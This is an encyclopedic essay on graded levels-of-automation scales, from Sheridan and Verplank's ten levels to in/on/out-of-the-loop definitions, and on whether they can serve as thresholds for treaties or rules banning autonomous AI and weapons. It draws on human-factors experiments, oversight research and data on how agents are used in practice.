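# Levels-of-automation scales as a basis for prohibiting AI autonomy

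## Graded scales of automation and what a prohibition needs from them

A graded scale of automation is an ordered list of levels that runs from full human control of a task to full machine control. Engineers have drawn up such scales since the 1970s. The best known are the ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for undersea robots in 1978 and the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. Both grade autonomy, meaning how far a system performs a task without human involvement. Designers use the scales to describe machines and to decide how much work to automate.

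Lawyers, diplomats and campaigners have since looked to the same kind of list as a basis for prohibitions. If the levels already have numbers or names, a treaty, statute or company pledge could set one as the threshold and prohibit every system at or above it. Proposals to ban "fully autonomous weapons" take their threshold from the top of a three-level list, and American and Chinese statements about keeping certain military decisions under human control are based more loosely on the same idea. Whether a list made for engineering can serve this legal purpose depends on what its levels mean and who decides which level a system belongs to.

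### Ordered levels, uneven steps

The numbers on a graded scale show only the order of the levels. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called such scales ordinal and gave the hardness of minerals as the classic example. Stevens classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information they carry. Lengths can only be multiplied by a constant, as when metres are converted to feet. This keeps their ratios the same, so "twice as long" is meaningful. The numbers on an ordinal scale can be changed in any way that keeps their order. Levels 1 to 10 could be renumbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 20, 21, 22, 90, 91 and 500 without changing the information. Level 4 would still be 4 but level 8 would become 90, so the claim that level 8 is "twice" level 4 depends only on the choice of labels.

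A ban on systems "at level 7 or above" depends only on the order of the levels, so it covers the same machines if the levels and the cutoff are renumbered without changing that order. Rules that do arithmetic on levels can give different results after renumbering. Suppose a treaty capped the average level of a country's drones at 5. A country with two drones at level 5 would comply, and so would a country with one at level 2 and one at level 8. Renumbering the levels in the same order could change these averages to 20 and 46. Stevens warned that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal, and the way engineers wrote the automation scales does not make their steps equal.

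Some researchers doubt even the order of the levels. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that a machine that gathers options seems to belong below one that chooses among them, but that gathering may give the machine more power if the person sees only the options it passes on. Software that cuts 500 job applications to three and leaves the final pick to a manager would rank low on the ten-level scale, although it has rejected 497 people. Johnson and colleagues add that virtually any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. For example, a car that can follow a road only when there is no traffic is fully autonomous at following empty roads. Sheridan and Verplank offered their levels for "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied them to whole missions.

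The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, went further and told it to abandon the debate over levels. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the board's reasoning that a mission consists of many functions that change and overlap, and that each can divide work between person and computer differently. The board was objecting to the use of levels to plan what to build next, so its verdict does not settle whether a rule can use them. But its reasoning does mean that a rule can assign a level only to a function, such as steering or firing, and not to a whole vehicle or AI model. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, illustrates this by comparing a mine with a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch and act on their own once someone has set them. Only the task makes one of them a weapon, so Scharre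 calls "full autonomy" meaningless unless the task is specified.

### In, on and out of the loop

The shortest graded scale in common use has three levels. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, defined them for armed robots. With a human in the loop, the robot selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does so without any human input or interaction. The terms also apply to other machines if one replaces "delivers force" with whatever the machine does.

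The difference between "in" and "on" the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes a machine that stops until a person takes a positive action from one that carries on without waiting. The first arrangement requires the person's consent, and the second gives the person a veto, which works only if used in time. A machine subject only to a veto will therefore keep going if its operator falls asleep, whereas one that needs consent will stop.

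A veto gives a person control only if they have a real chance to use it. In a paper for the UN weapons talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) said the operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working link or physical control. A supervisor who lacks any of these can watch the machine but not control it. Human Rights Watch's definition reflects this by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is very limited. The Human Rights Watch report also quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, warning that oversight fails if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp". A three-level scale has no separate category for this nominal approval, given by a person who lacks the time, information or authority to refuse.

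Authors do not all draw the lines between the three levels in the same place. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its terms with those in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons and found that the directive's "autonomous weapon system" includes human-supervised, or on-the-loop, weapons. A ban that used the directive's term would therefore cover every on-the-loop weapon, while a ban that used Human Rights Watch's terms would cover an on-the-loop weapon only if its supervision were too limited to count.

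### Capability, permission and use

Suppose a dental practice uses an AI model to answer emails from patients who want to move an appointment. On Monday the model drafts each reply and waits for the receptionist to press "send". On Tuesday the practice changes the settings so that each reply goes out after ten minutes unless the receptionist cancels it. On Wednesday replies go out immediately and nobody looks at them. These changes move the human from in the loop to on the loop to out of the loop without any change to the model.

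The system's capability (what it could do if the practice allowed it) was the same on all three days, but its permission (what the settings, access rights and rules let it do) changed each day. Actual use can differ from both. If the phone rings all Monday morning and the receptionist presses "send" on forty drafts without opening them, the settings still require consent, but the patients receive what they would have received on Wednesday.

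Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from capability, and they base their scheme on that separation. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. The paper sketches how one imagined agent, with the same model, tools and user request throughout, would work at five levels of autonomy, from a helper that acts when called to a system whose user only observes.

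Engineers at ExxonMobil have applied a similar split to working systems. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give each system one grade for what it can do and another for what the company authorises it to do. They place an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data at the fourth of five capability levels, which means it can pursue a goal through many steps unsupervised. The company runs it at the third permission level, where a supervisor approves consequential actions, because a careless repair could corrupt other data downstream. A second system, which helps engineers interpret some 20,000 field reports a year, may only advise, although it could carry out tasks itself. The company graded its own systems, so the paper is better evidence that capability and permission can differ than that outsiders would agree on the grades.

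In this framework, reviewers first ask what a system can do and then authorise that much autonomy or less. A prohibition cannot assume that people will keep a system's permissions within its capabilities. Bradshaw and colleagues describe two opposite errors. NASA's engineers micromanaged early Mars rovers that could have done more alone, because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. In other cases, people let a machine act freely in situations beyond its competence. A crude weapon that recognises targets badly can still have permission to fire without an order, and reviewers who test only capability might pass it as too primitive to matter.

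The fullest figures on actual use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and other software built on its models. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action, but users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. In the terms used above, users move from consent to veto. The data cover one company's products, mostly in software work, in late 2025 and early 2026. Even so, they count against grading a product by its default settings, because so many sessions used other settings.

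### Why drafters turn to a level of autonomy

A government can restrict a technology at several points. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists access to the underlying technology, development, production and use. For AI, the chance to intervene at the early points passes quickly. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), who studied why some arms bans held and others collapsed, stress that AI is a general-purpose technology with countless civilian applications and is already widely available. Once anyone can download a capable model, no treaty can recall the copies. Restrictions on use remain possible, because a state that has such a model can still promise never to let it launch a weapon without a person's approval, and a company can make the same promise for its customers.

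A promise to limit AI autonomy needs a threshold that fits in a joint statement and that parties with different machines can share. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of arms control depends on whether states want a limit and whether it is feasible. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists clear lines among the conditions that help, but concedes that they are hard to draw for AI. "A human must approve each strike" looks like a clear line, and it remains usable as AI systems change. Zheng and colleagues defined their levels by observable behaviour and decision-making authority because levels tied to particular models or benchmarks soon go out of date.

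The drawback of restricting only use is that the capability remains. The dental practice went from consent to no oversight in two days by changing settings, and a ministry could do the same with a targeting system even faster. A pledge about use is therefore easy to adopt late and easy to abandon, and much of its value depends on whether anyone else would notice it being abandoned. An essay on verifying AI agreements in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, frames the practical problem as four questions: what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else the inspection would disclose, and whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

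### What a prohibition must contain

A prohibition based on a graded scale needs four parts, as an urban speed limit shows: an activity (driving on these streets), a threshold (50 kilometres an hour), a test (a radar reading) and someone to apply the test (the police). The rule "no fully autonomous AI" sets a threshold but doesn't specify the activity, the test or who applies it.

The activity matters because a level of automation applies to a particular function. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reviewed attempts to define human control over weapons and found that formulas meant for every weapon and every use were either too permissive or too restrictive. Their example of a formula that is too permissive is a Dutch approach that treats commanders as exercising control when they plan an attack, whatever the weapon does later.

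The test is the part most often missing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) observes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy. Most existing evaluations rely on capability benchmarks, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The dental practice would get the same benchmark score on all three days. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent by reading the code that runs it, without putting the agent to work. That could reveal whether the software stops for approval, but not whether the person approving reads anything.

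Four questions bring out how a given rule handles these difficulties, whether it comes from road law, a weapons treaty or a contract.

1. **What does the scale grade?** It may be the design of a system, the permission it has in a particular deployment, or its use at the moment. An inspector can examine a design before sale, but the owner may later change the settings. Use at the moment is closest to the harm, and checking it takes records of what the machine and the person each did.

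2. **Who assigns the level, and on what evidence?** The SAE standard, as *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) quotes it, holds that "Levels are assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. That is harmless in a vocabulary for engineers. In a prohibition it would let the regulated party decide whether the rule applies.

3. **Where does the forbidden threshold fall?** A ban that begins where the human can no longer intervene permits every veto arrangement, including those with seconds to react. A ban that begins where the machine stops waiting for approval forbids them all, along with defensive systems that have to act faster than a person can.

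4. **What danger remains in systems below it?** Autonomy and risk are different quantities. Anthropic had its own model score nearly a million actions by AI agents from 1 to 10 on each. Moving reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, and sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. The scores are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulations. On those figures, a ban on everything above 5 for autonomy would stop the reminders and allow the work with the chemicals.

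## The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

The most widely cited graded scale comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Man-Machine Systems Lab, reviewed how people could operate unmanned submersibles and their mechanical arms from a distance. The US Office of Naval Research sponsored the research, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory. Most of the report's 188 pages deal with sensors, control sticks, programming languages and the performance of human operators, and the ten levels appear in a single table.

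Undersea work had made the division of tasks between people and computers a practical problem. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying in alarming numbers, and computers were becoming small and cheap enough to help run a remote vehicle. Fully autonomous robots for one-off jobs did not exist, and the MIT group thought nobody yet understood how to build them. Its laboratory was developing a system called SUPERMAN, which let an operator program a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator recorded the movements by pressing buttons. The arm then gave the nut half a turn, tugged at it, measured the resistance and repeated the cycle until the nut came free. The operator could take back control by pulling the control stick or pressing "stop."

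Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 levels gave designers a way to compare such arrangements. *Unsafe At Any Level* reports Sheridan's remark, forty years later, that the levels were never intended to be "a prescription for designing automation". Lawyers can still borrow them, but the original table came with no procedure for deciding which level a machine belongs to and no body to decide it, because designers comparing their own sketches didn't need either.

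### From a table to a list

The 1978 table described each level in a sentence. Beside the descriptions, separate columns showed which steps of a decision the human and the computer each performed at that level. The steps were requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it.

Most people now know the scale from the shorter version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), which gave each level one line and dropped the columns. The one-line wording had already appeared in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), which Parasuraman and Wickens helped edit. Here are both versions in plain words.

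| Level | 1978 table | 2000 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing the action to the computer to carry out. | The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action. |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options. | The computer offers a complete set of options. |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore. | The computer narrows the options to a few. |
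| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take. | The computer suggests one option. |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. | The computer allows the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out. |
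| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did. | The computer acts, then always informs the person. |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked. | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked. |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person. | The computer acts and decides whether to inform the person. |
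| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the person. | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person. |

The most important change for a prohibition is at level 6. In Sheridan and Verplank's version, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the 2000 list gives the person only a "restricted time to veto". A machine that allows half a second for objections would meet the 2000 description but not the original.

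The bottom of the scale changed too, because shortening the table mixed up deciding on an action with performing it. SUPERMAN's nut-removing arm fits level 1 in the 1978 table, because the operator chose the job, recorded the movements and pressed the button, and the computer only carried the job out. The arm does not fit level 1 in the 2000 list, where the person takes every action, or the higher levels, since the computer neither offered options nor recommended anything.

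Without the columns, a drafter also loses some useful vocabulary. With them, a drafter could write a rule such as "the computer may not start the action until the person has approved it", which someone who has never heard of the scale can understand. "No system above level 5" means much the same thing, but only to readers who have the right list, and several lists are in circulation. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a ten-level model that runs from 0 to 9, with a hypothetical level 10 on top. A treaty that refers to a level by number would therefore have to include the list on which the number is based.

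Any ban from a given level upwards also relies on the order of the levels, which is open to question. The National Research Council panel described its scales as "qualitative, relative levels of automation" and added that it did not intend them as ordinal representations. Although the list runs from "low" to "high", what it measures changes partway up. From level 5 to level 7 the person loses influence over whether the action happens, while from level 7 to level 9 the person loses only information about an action the computer has already taken. It is at least debatable whether an unreported action involves more automation than a reported one.

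### Four stages of one task

Besides shortening the table, Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level at each. Two years earlier, the National Research Council had used three stages. It combined acquiring and analysing information, and it treated carrying out the action as either manual or automatic. In its scheme, the ten-level list properly described only the selection of an action.

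TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, shows why this matters. It acquires information by sending radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose replies give their position and altitude. It analyses the replies to work out whether any aircraft is a threat. If one is, it selects a climb or a descent, and coordinates the choice with the other aircraft if that also has TCAS. Then it announces the manoeuvre to the crew. It normally does not operate the controls, and the pilot has about five seconds to respond.

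No single level describes TCAS well. It senses and analyses without the crew. Its choice of manoeuvre is at level 4 on the 2000 list, because it suggests one option, and the crew carries out the manoeuvre entirely by hand. If a regulator recorded TCAS as "level 4", TCAS would have the same rating as a program that suggests a turn after an air traffic controller types in the positions of two aircraft. If the regulator went by the most automated stage instead, readers could wrongly conclude that TCAS flies the aircraft.

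Airbus has worked on a version in which the aircraft performs the manoeuvre itself. The sensing, the analysis and the choice between climbing and descending could stay the same, but the pilot would go from flying the manoeuvre to, at most, overriding it. A rule about automatic manoeuvres would have to refer to the last stage, performing the manoeuvre, because if it graded "the system", people could dispute which of the four stages counted.

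A ban that targets the moment of action also misses the early stages, where software can narrow what a person sees, as it did with the 500 job applications. The National Research Council panel lists removing irrelevant items from a controller's screen as one thing automation can do with information. If the software wrongly removes an aircraft, a controller working at level 5 may approve an instruction that sends another aircraft into its path.

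Even a single stage can contain several levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to software that helps people explore data and make charts. Dupo, one of these tools, adapts charts to different screens. It offers its user a choice of designs, but a simplified module recommends a single next step. The reviewers found only five of the ten levels among the tools, and at the highest of these, the system acts and then informs the person. The sample shows that a product's name is a poor guide to its level, but it provides little evidence about weapons or aircraft.

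The panel also came close to a prohibition in its advice on air traffic control, where it wanted to hold tasks with uncertain or risky consequences to lower levels of automation. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable results, so a computer may decide to do it. Sending an instruction to a pilot is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. The permitted level therefore depends on the task. A single threshold strict enough for the instruction would needlessly restrict the handover, and Anthropic's scores for chemicals and meeting reminders showed the same problem.

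### Where a ban could begin

A drafter who still wants to use the list has to choose the level at which the prohibition starts. The line between levels 5 and 6 separates acting only with a person's consent from acting unless a person vetoes it, and the dental practice crossed that line when it changed its email settings on Tuesday.

An inspector can learn more afterwards about human oversight if the machine needed approval to act than if it acted unless vetoed. A record of approval proves at least that somebody pressed a button, though perhaps without reading. If the record contains no veto, the inspector can't tell from it whether the operator reviewed the decision carefully, lost the connection or was absent.

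Requiring human consent adds risk when delay is dangerous. Japanese investigators who studied 359 head-on and rear-end collisions found that about 38% of the drivers had neither braked nor steered to avoid the crash. An emergency brake that waited for approval would not help a driver who does nothing. Some combat aircraft have a comparable system for avoiding the ground, which warns the pilot to pull up, takes control if the pilot fails to respond, and hands control back once the terrain is clear. A ban on level 6 and above would prohibit both this system and brakes that act without approval, so it would need exceptions. Each exception would have to describe a task and an emergency, and the scale has no terms for either.

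Some researchers place the start of autonomy even lower. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) reprints the ten levels with a later grouping that labels levels 1 to 4 "no autonomy". Under that grouping, a ban on any autonomy would start at level 5 and outlaw machines that act only with approval, which few people who call for human control want.

Moving the line up to between levels 6 and 7 would permit machines that give people time to veto an action and forbid those that inform people only after acting. A person would then always hear about an action while it could still be stopped. But the 2000 list sets no minimum for the time allowed, so a developer could move a machine from level 7 to level 6 by adding a half-second countdown, without giving its supervisor any real control. The line can also forbid the safer of two arrangements. Suppose a level 7 program moves a meeting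 and then tells the organiser, who can move it back, while a level 6 program gives its owner ten seconds to stop a bank transfer that nobody can reverse.

A ban on level 10 alone would have the widest appeal but the least effect. At level 10 the computer ignores the person, whereas at level 8 it informs the person on request. If "ignores" means that the computer tells the person nothing, a developer could move a machine out of level 10 by adding a log file that the owner may ask to read, without changing what the machine does. "Ignores" could also mean that the computer disregards orders to stop. That would be a much more serious property to forbid, but the treaty would have to specify this meaning, because the descriptions of levels 7 to 9 do not mention whether anyone can interrupt the machine.

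### An illustration at level 6

In a hypothetical example, software at a water company proposes closing valves when it detects a leak. Each proposal appears on an engineer's screen, and the valve closes after 20 seconds unless the engineer vetoes the proposal. The engineer needs 15 seconds to check a proposal against the map and the pressure readings.

One proposal arrives at noon. The engineer finishes checking it 15 seconds later and has 5 seconds left to stop it, so the veto works as its designers intended.

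The next day, three proposals arrive together at noon. The engineer again needs 15 seconds to check each one, but the time for all three runs out after 20 seconds, so two valves close without review. The software is at level 6 on both days, so a ban beginning at level 7 would allow it.

The engineer could veto the two unchecked proposals to prevent an unreviewed closure, but that might leave a burst main running. If the company did this routinely, the software would in effect need consent whenever it was busy. Level 5 always requires consent, so no valve would close until the engineer had checked the proposal to close it. Checking all three would take 45 seconds, so the last leak would run for that long instead of 20 seconds.

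The company would need a window of more than 45 seconds to keep the veto and have one engineer review all three proposals. Even a long window is not enough if proposals keep arriving faster than the engineer can check them. If one arrives every 10 seconds and each takes 15 seconds to check, the engineer can review at most two-thirds of them over a long shift. The level is the same whatever the window's length or the arrival rate.

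The 1978 wording would at least have distinguished the two cases. The engineer had time to stop the single proposal, though hardly "plenty", but had no time to check two of the three that came together. Under that wording, the software's level would depend on how busy the engineer was, so nobody could certify it from the design alone.

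## Whether the level of automation predicts performance and failure

A ban that starts at a certain level is useful only if danger rises there. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether it does by giving people the same task with different amounts of automation, letting the automation work for a while and then making it fail. They measure how well the person and machine perform together before the failure and how well the person copes alone after it.

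### Taking over from a failed machine

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgement. According to a review by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, they compared five arrangements: manual work, decision support, "consensual" AI (which needed the person's consent), "monitored" AI (which acted unless the person vetoed it) and full automation. Full automation gave the worst results.

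After the expert system failed, participants with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Endsley and Kiris concluded that situation awareness most likely fell because people had gone from working out answers themselves to watching the expert system do it.

Kaber, Onal and Endsley tested the idea in 2000 on the remote handling of nuclear material. More automation helped somewhat while it worked and reduced the operators' workload, but it also left them less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure. However, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) used a different control task and found that awareness improved with automation while recovery hardly changed.

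Because single experiments disagree, a team that included Christopher Wickens, who had helped devise the four stages, pooled 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. The team's main finding was that more automation brings better results while it works and worse results when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) compares this pattern to felling trees, where the tallest trees fall hardest.

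The team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of +1 means results improved at every step up in automation, −1 means they worsened at every step, and 0 means there was no overall trend.

| Task | Results while automation works | Results after it fails | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with an expert system (1995) | no figure | −0.84 | −0.84 |
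| Dynamic control task (1999) | +0.64 | +0.03 | +0.60 |
| Remote handling of nuclear material (2000) | +0.32 | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Average across experiments | +0.51 | −0.34 | −0.29 |

The averages cover 16 experiments for routine results, nine for recovery and 11 for awareness. Ranks suit an ordinal scale, but they omit the size of an effect, so a one-second delay counts the same as a one-minute delay if both are statistically significant. The table therefore supports the claim that recovery tends to get worse as automation increases, but doesn't show how much worse.

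### Where the losses grow

The meta-analysis also found something close to a threshold between automation that analyses information and automation that helps select an action. In the six experiments whose conditions ran from one to the other, the correlation between automation and recovery was −0.90, against −0.34 overall. The team's explanation is that people don't keep track of the situation when the automation chooses actions for them.

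The evidence for this boundary is weak. Only two of the six experiments measured recovery from a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. The team also looked for the boundary after it had the main results, so the finding is worth testing in new experiments but is a poor basis for a treaty.

Even if the boundary is real, a ban that began there would be much stricter than most advocates of human control want, because it would cover software that recommends an action and leaves a person to carry it out. The ban would apply to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The meta-analysis did not test for a second jump between consent and veto, which would be a more natural place for a drafter to put the threshold. It also found no level below which automation brings benefits without impairing recovery.

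*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation, and partial automation in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and tracking errors were highest under manual control. The researchers concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release because doing so improves performance. This supports requiring the pilot's consent for this task, but faster responses to a monitoring task are only indirect evidence about whether the pilot would have refused a bad target.

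Even if people reliably recover less well from failures at a higher level of automation, that would not show that the higher level is more dangerous overall. In a hypothetical hospital pharmacy, one program displays test results and leaves the pharmacist to choose the dose, while another recommends a dose. Pharmacists using the first program make 40 mistakes in 10,000 routine cases and get 10% of cases wrong when the program fails. With the second, they make only 10 mistakes in 10,000 routine cases but get 50% of cases wrong when it fails.

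With 20 failures for every 10,000 routine cases, the first program leads to 42 mistakes and the second to 20. With 200 failures, the first leads to 60 and the second to 110. If all mistakes do equal harm, the second program is worse only when there are more than 75 failures. The second program's level of automation is the same at every failure rate, so a regulator who wanted to reduce mistakes would also need to know the failure rate.

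### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies recruited anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military staff a task outside their expertise. In a study of working air traffic controllers, the degree of automation made no significant difference to any of the measures. Airline pilots in another study did better with more automation, but that study gave no figure for recovery. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may predict how students perform simple tasks after a few hours of training, but they see little evidence that levels predict how experts perform complex ones.

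Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, who had run the nuclear-handling experiment. Inconsistent results had worried Kaber too, and he wanted more detailed scales. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) summarized his proposal that researchers should describe how people actually respond to each level and build the scales from that. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered that adjusting the existing trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning thought more detail would not fix an idea whose predictions had been poor for 65 years.

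In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they then tested the trade-off on experts. Licensed operating crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. In one condition they worked manually, and in the other three, software guided them with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, though it had been predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

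Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the study did not test how crews recover from a failure of the automation itself. A valve in the plant stuck open, but the software that guided the crews kept working, and working software would be expected to help people deal with a broken valve. They also said that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current readings. Each condition had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference, and the study did not measure routine performance. Finally, the crews' own ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

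Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Wickens and colleagues called the question open for real workplaces, which seems right. The simulator study did not refute the trade-off, because it never made the automation fail, and the critics could not point to a body of experiments with experts that confirmed the trade-off.

Attention also depends on motivation. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) list loss of awareness among the pitfalls of automation, but they also note experiments in which automated driving improved awareness. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive, probably because they don't have to steer and have more time to look around. Two drivers in identical cars at the same level of automation may therefore differ widely in how ready they are to take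 over.

Newer research has not clearly answered whether the level of automation predicts performance and failure. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies of people supervising partly automated cars found an unsuitable mental workload, while others found one similar to manual driving. In the nuclear industry, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation in a simulated emergency, and *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a new facility for such comparisons. Reactor developers have an economic reason to want more automation, so the question will matter in practice.

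### How approval becomes nominal

Complacency and automation bias can make a person's approval worthless even when the system waits for it. Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely because it has been reliable. Automation bias means trusting its output over other evidence. A reviewer with this bias may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow bad advice that a quick check would have exposed.

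A clerk who must approve 200 supplier payments a day, prepared by software that gets one in 1,000 wrong, will receive a bad payment about once every five working days. If a proper check takes two minutes, the whole batch takes six hours and 40 minutes, while a ten-second glance at each payment takes 33 minutes in total. On most days both methods give the same result, so the clerk soon learns to glance.

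Better software makes it more tempting to approve payments without reading the screen. If the error rate drops to one in 10,000, the clerk will see a bad payment about once every ten weeks. Each proper check is then less likely to find anything, and the clerk gets less practice at recognising bad payments. When one does arrive, the screen may show everything needed to reject it, but a clerk who has not read the screen has no grounds for refusing, so the approval is nominal even though nobody withheld the information.

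An employer can produce the same result by allowing one hour for the 200 payments, which leaves 18 seconds for each. A law could require enough time for a proper check, but it is much harder to require attention. In both cases the software waits for consent, so it is at level 5 on the ten-level scale, and the log contains 200 approvals a day.

An inspector could learn more by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the clerk rejects. This measures how well a particular reviewer performs under particular conditions, which inspecting the software cannot do. The test would be easier to run on payments than in rare emergencies, where a planted error might itself be dangerous. Better displays may also help. Slides from NASA's online engineering academy recommend transparency, meaning that the machine makes its workings visible, to reduce the problems that follow when automation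 fails. Two systems at the same level of automation could therefore carry different risks if one has a clearer display.

### Objections to the scales themselves

Some critics think levels would be the wrong idea even if the experiments had given consistent results. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the co-chairs of the board's task force called studies of levels "counter-productive" because such studies focus on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. The military services had turned the levels into development roadmaps, treating each level as a more advanced product than the one below. According to the task force, this encouraged brittle designs that needed extra staff when conditions changed.

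The task force wanted designers to ask instead which tasks the computer takes over for the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander, how that division changes between launch and landing, and what problems each gain creates elsewhere. In one example from the report, commanders demanded far more coverage from surveillance drones than the original plans allowed for. It was then not uncommon for 170 people to support a single air patrol by these unmanned aircraft.

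Much of this criticism does not apply to law. The Pentagon had asked the task force to find ways to use autonomy "more aggressively", and the task force disliked levels partly because they fed fears of uncontrolled machines. Someone drafting a prohibition may share those fears.

The point that levels apply only to single functions matters for law, and so does the board's claim that people supervise every system to some degree. The board concluded that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. A government that accepts this view could sign a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" without giving up any of its weapons.

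Airlines provide a closer test, because some of them wrote levels into rules that pilots had to follow. According to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines found that their policies were based on a single scale of automation, while pilots could switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in different combinations. The airlines dropped the rigid levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. They wanted good flying and could rely on trained pilots to use their discretion, but a prohibition has to bind people who may want to evade it, so it cannot leave the choice to them. It will still run into the same problem if a product has many features that its owner can switch on separately.

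In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues start instead from how people and machines depend on each other in a task, and ask for three properties. Observability means that each can see what the other is doing. Predictability means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them. Directability means that one can influence what the other does. Lawmakers could turn these into requirements, for example that an operator must see a drone's intended target and be able to redirect the drone within a stated time. Unlike a level of automation, such a requirement describes something an inspector can test. It would not replace a prohibition, though, because a drone could meet all three conditions and still fire without waiting for approval.

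In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman replaces the single scale from human control to machine control with two separate axes, human control and automation, so a product can score high on both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when. On a one-dimensional scale, more automation must mean less human control, so a ban on high automation could prohibit machines that people control well. This is a good reason to base a prohibition on what the person can do. The objection is weaker against a rule that requires consent before a particular action, because such a rule already applies only to the control axis.

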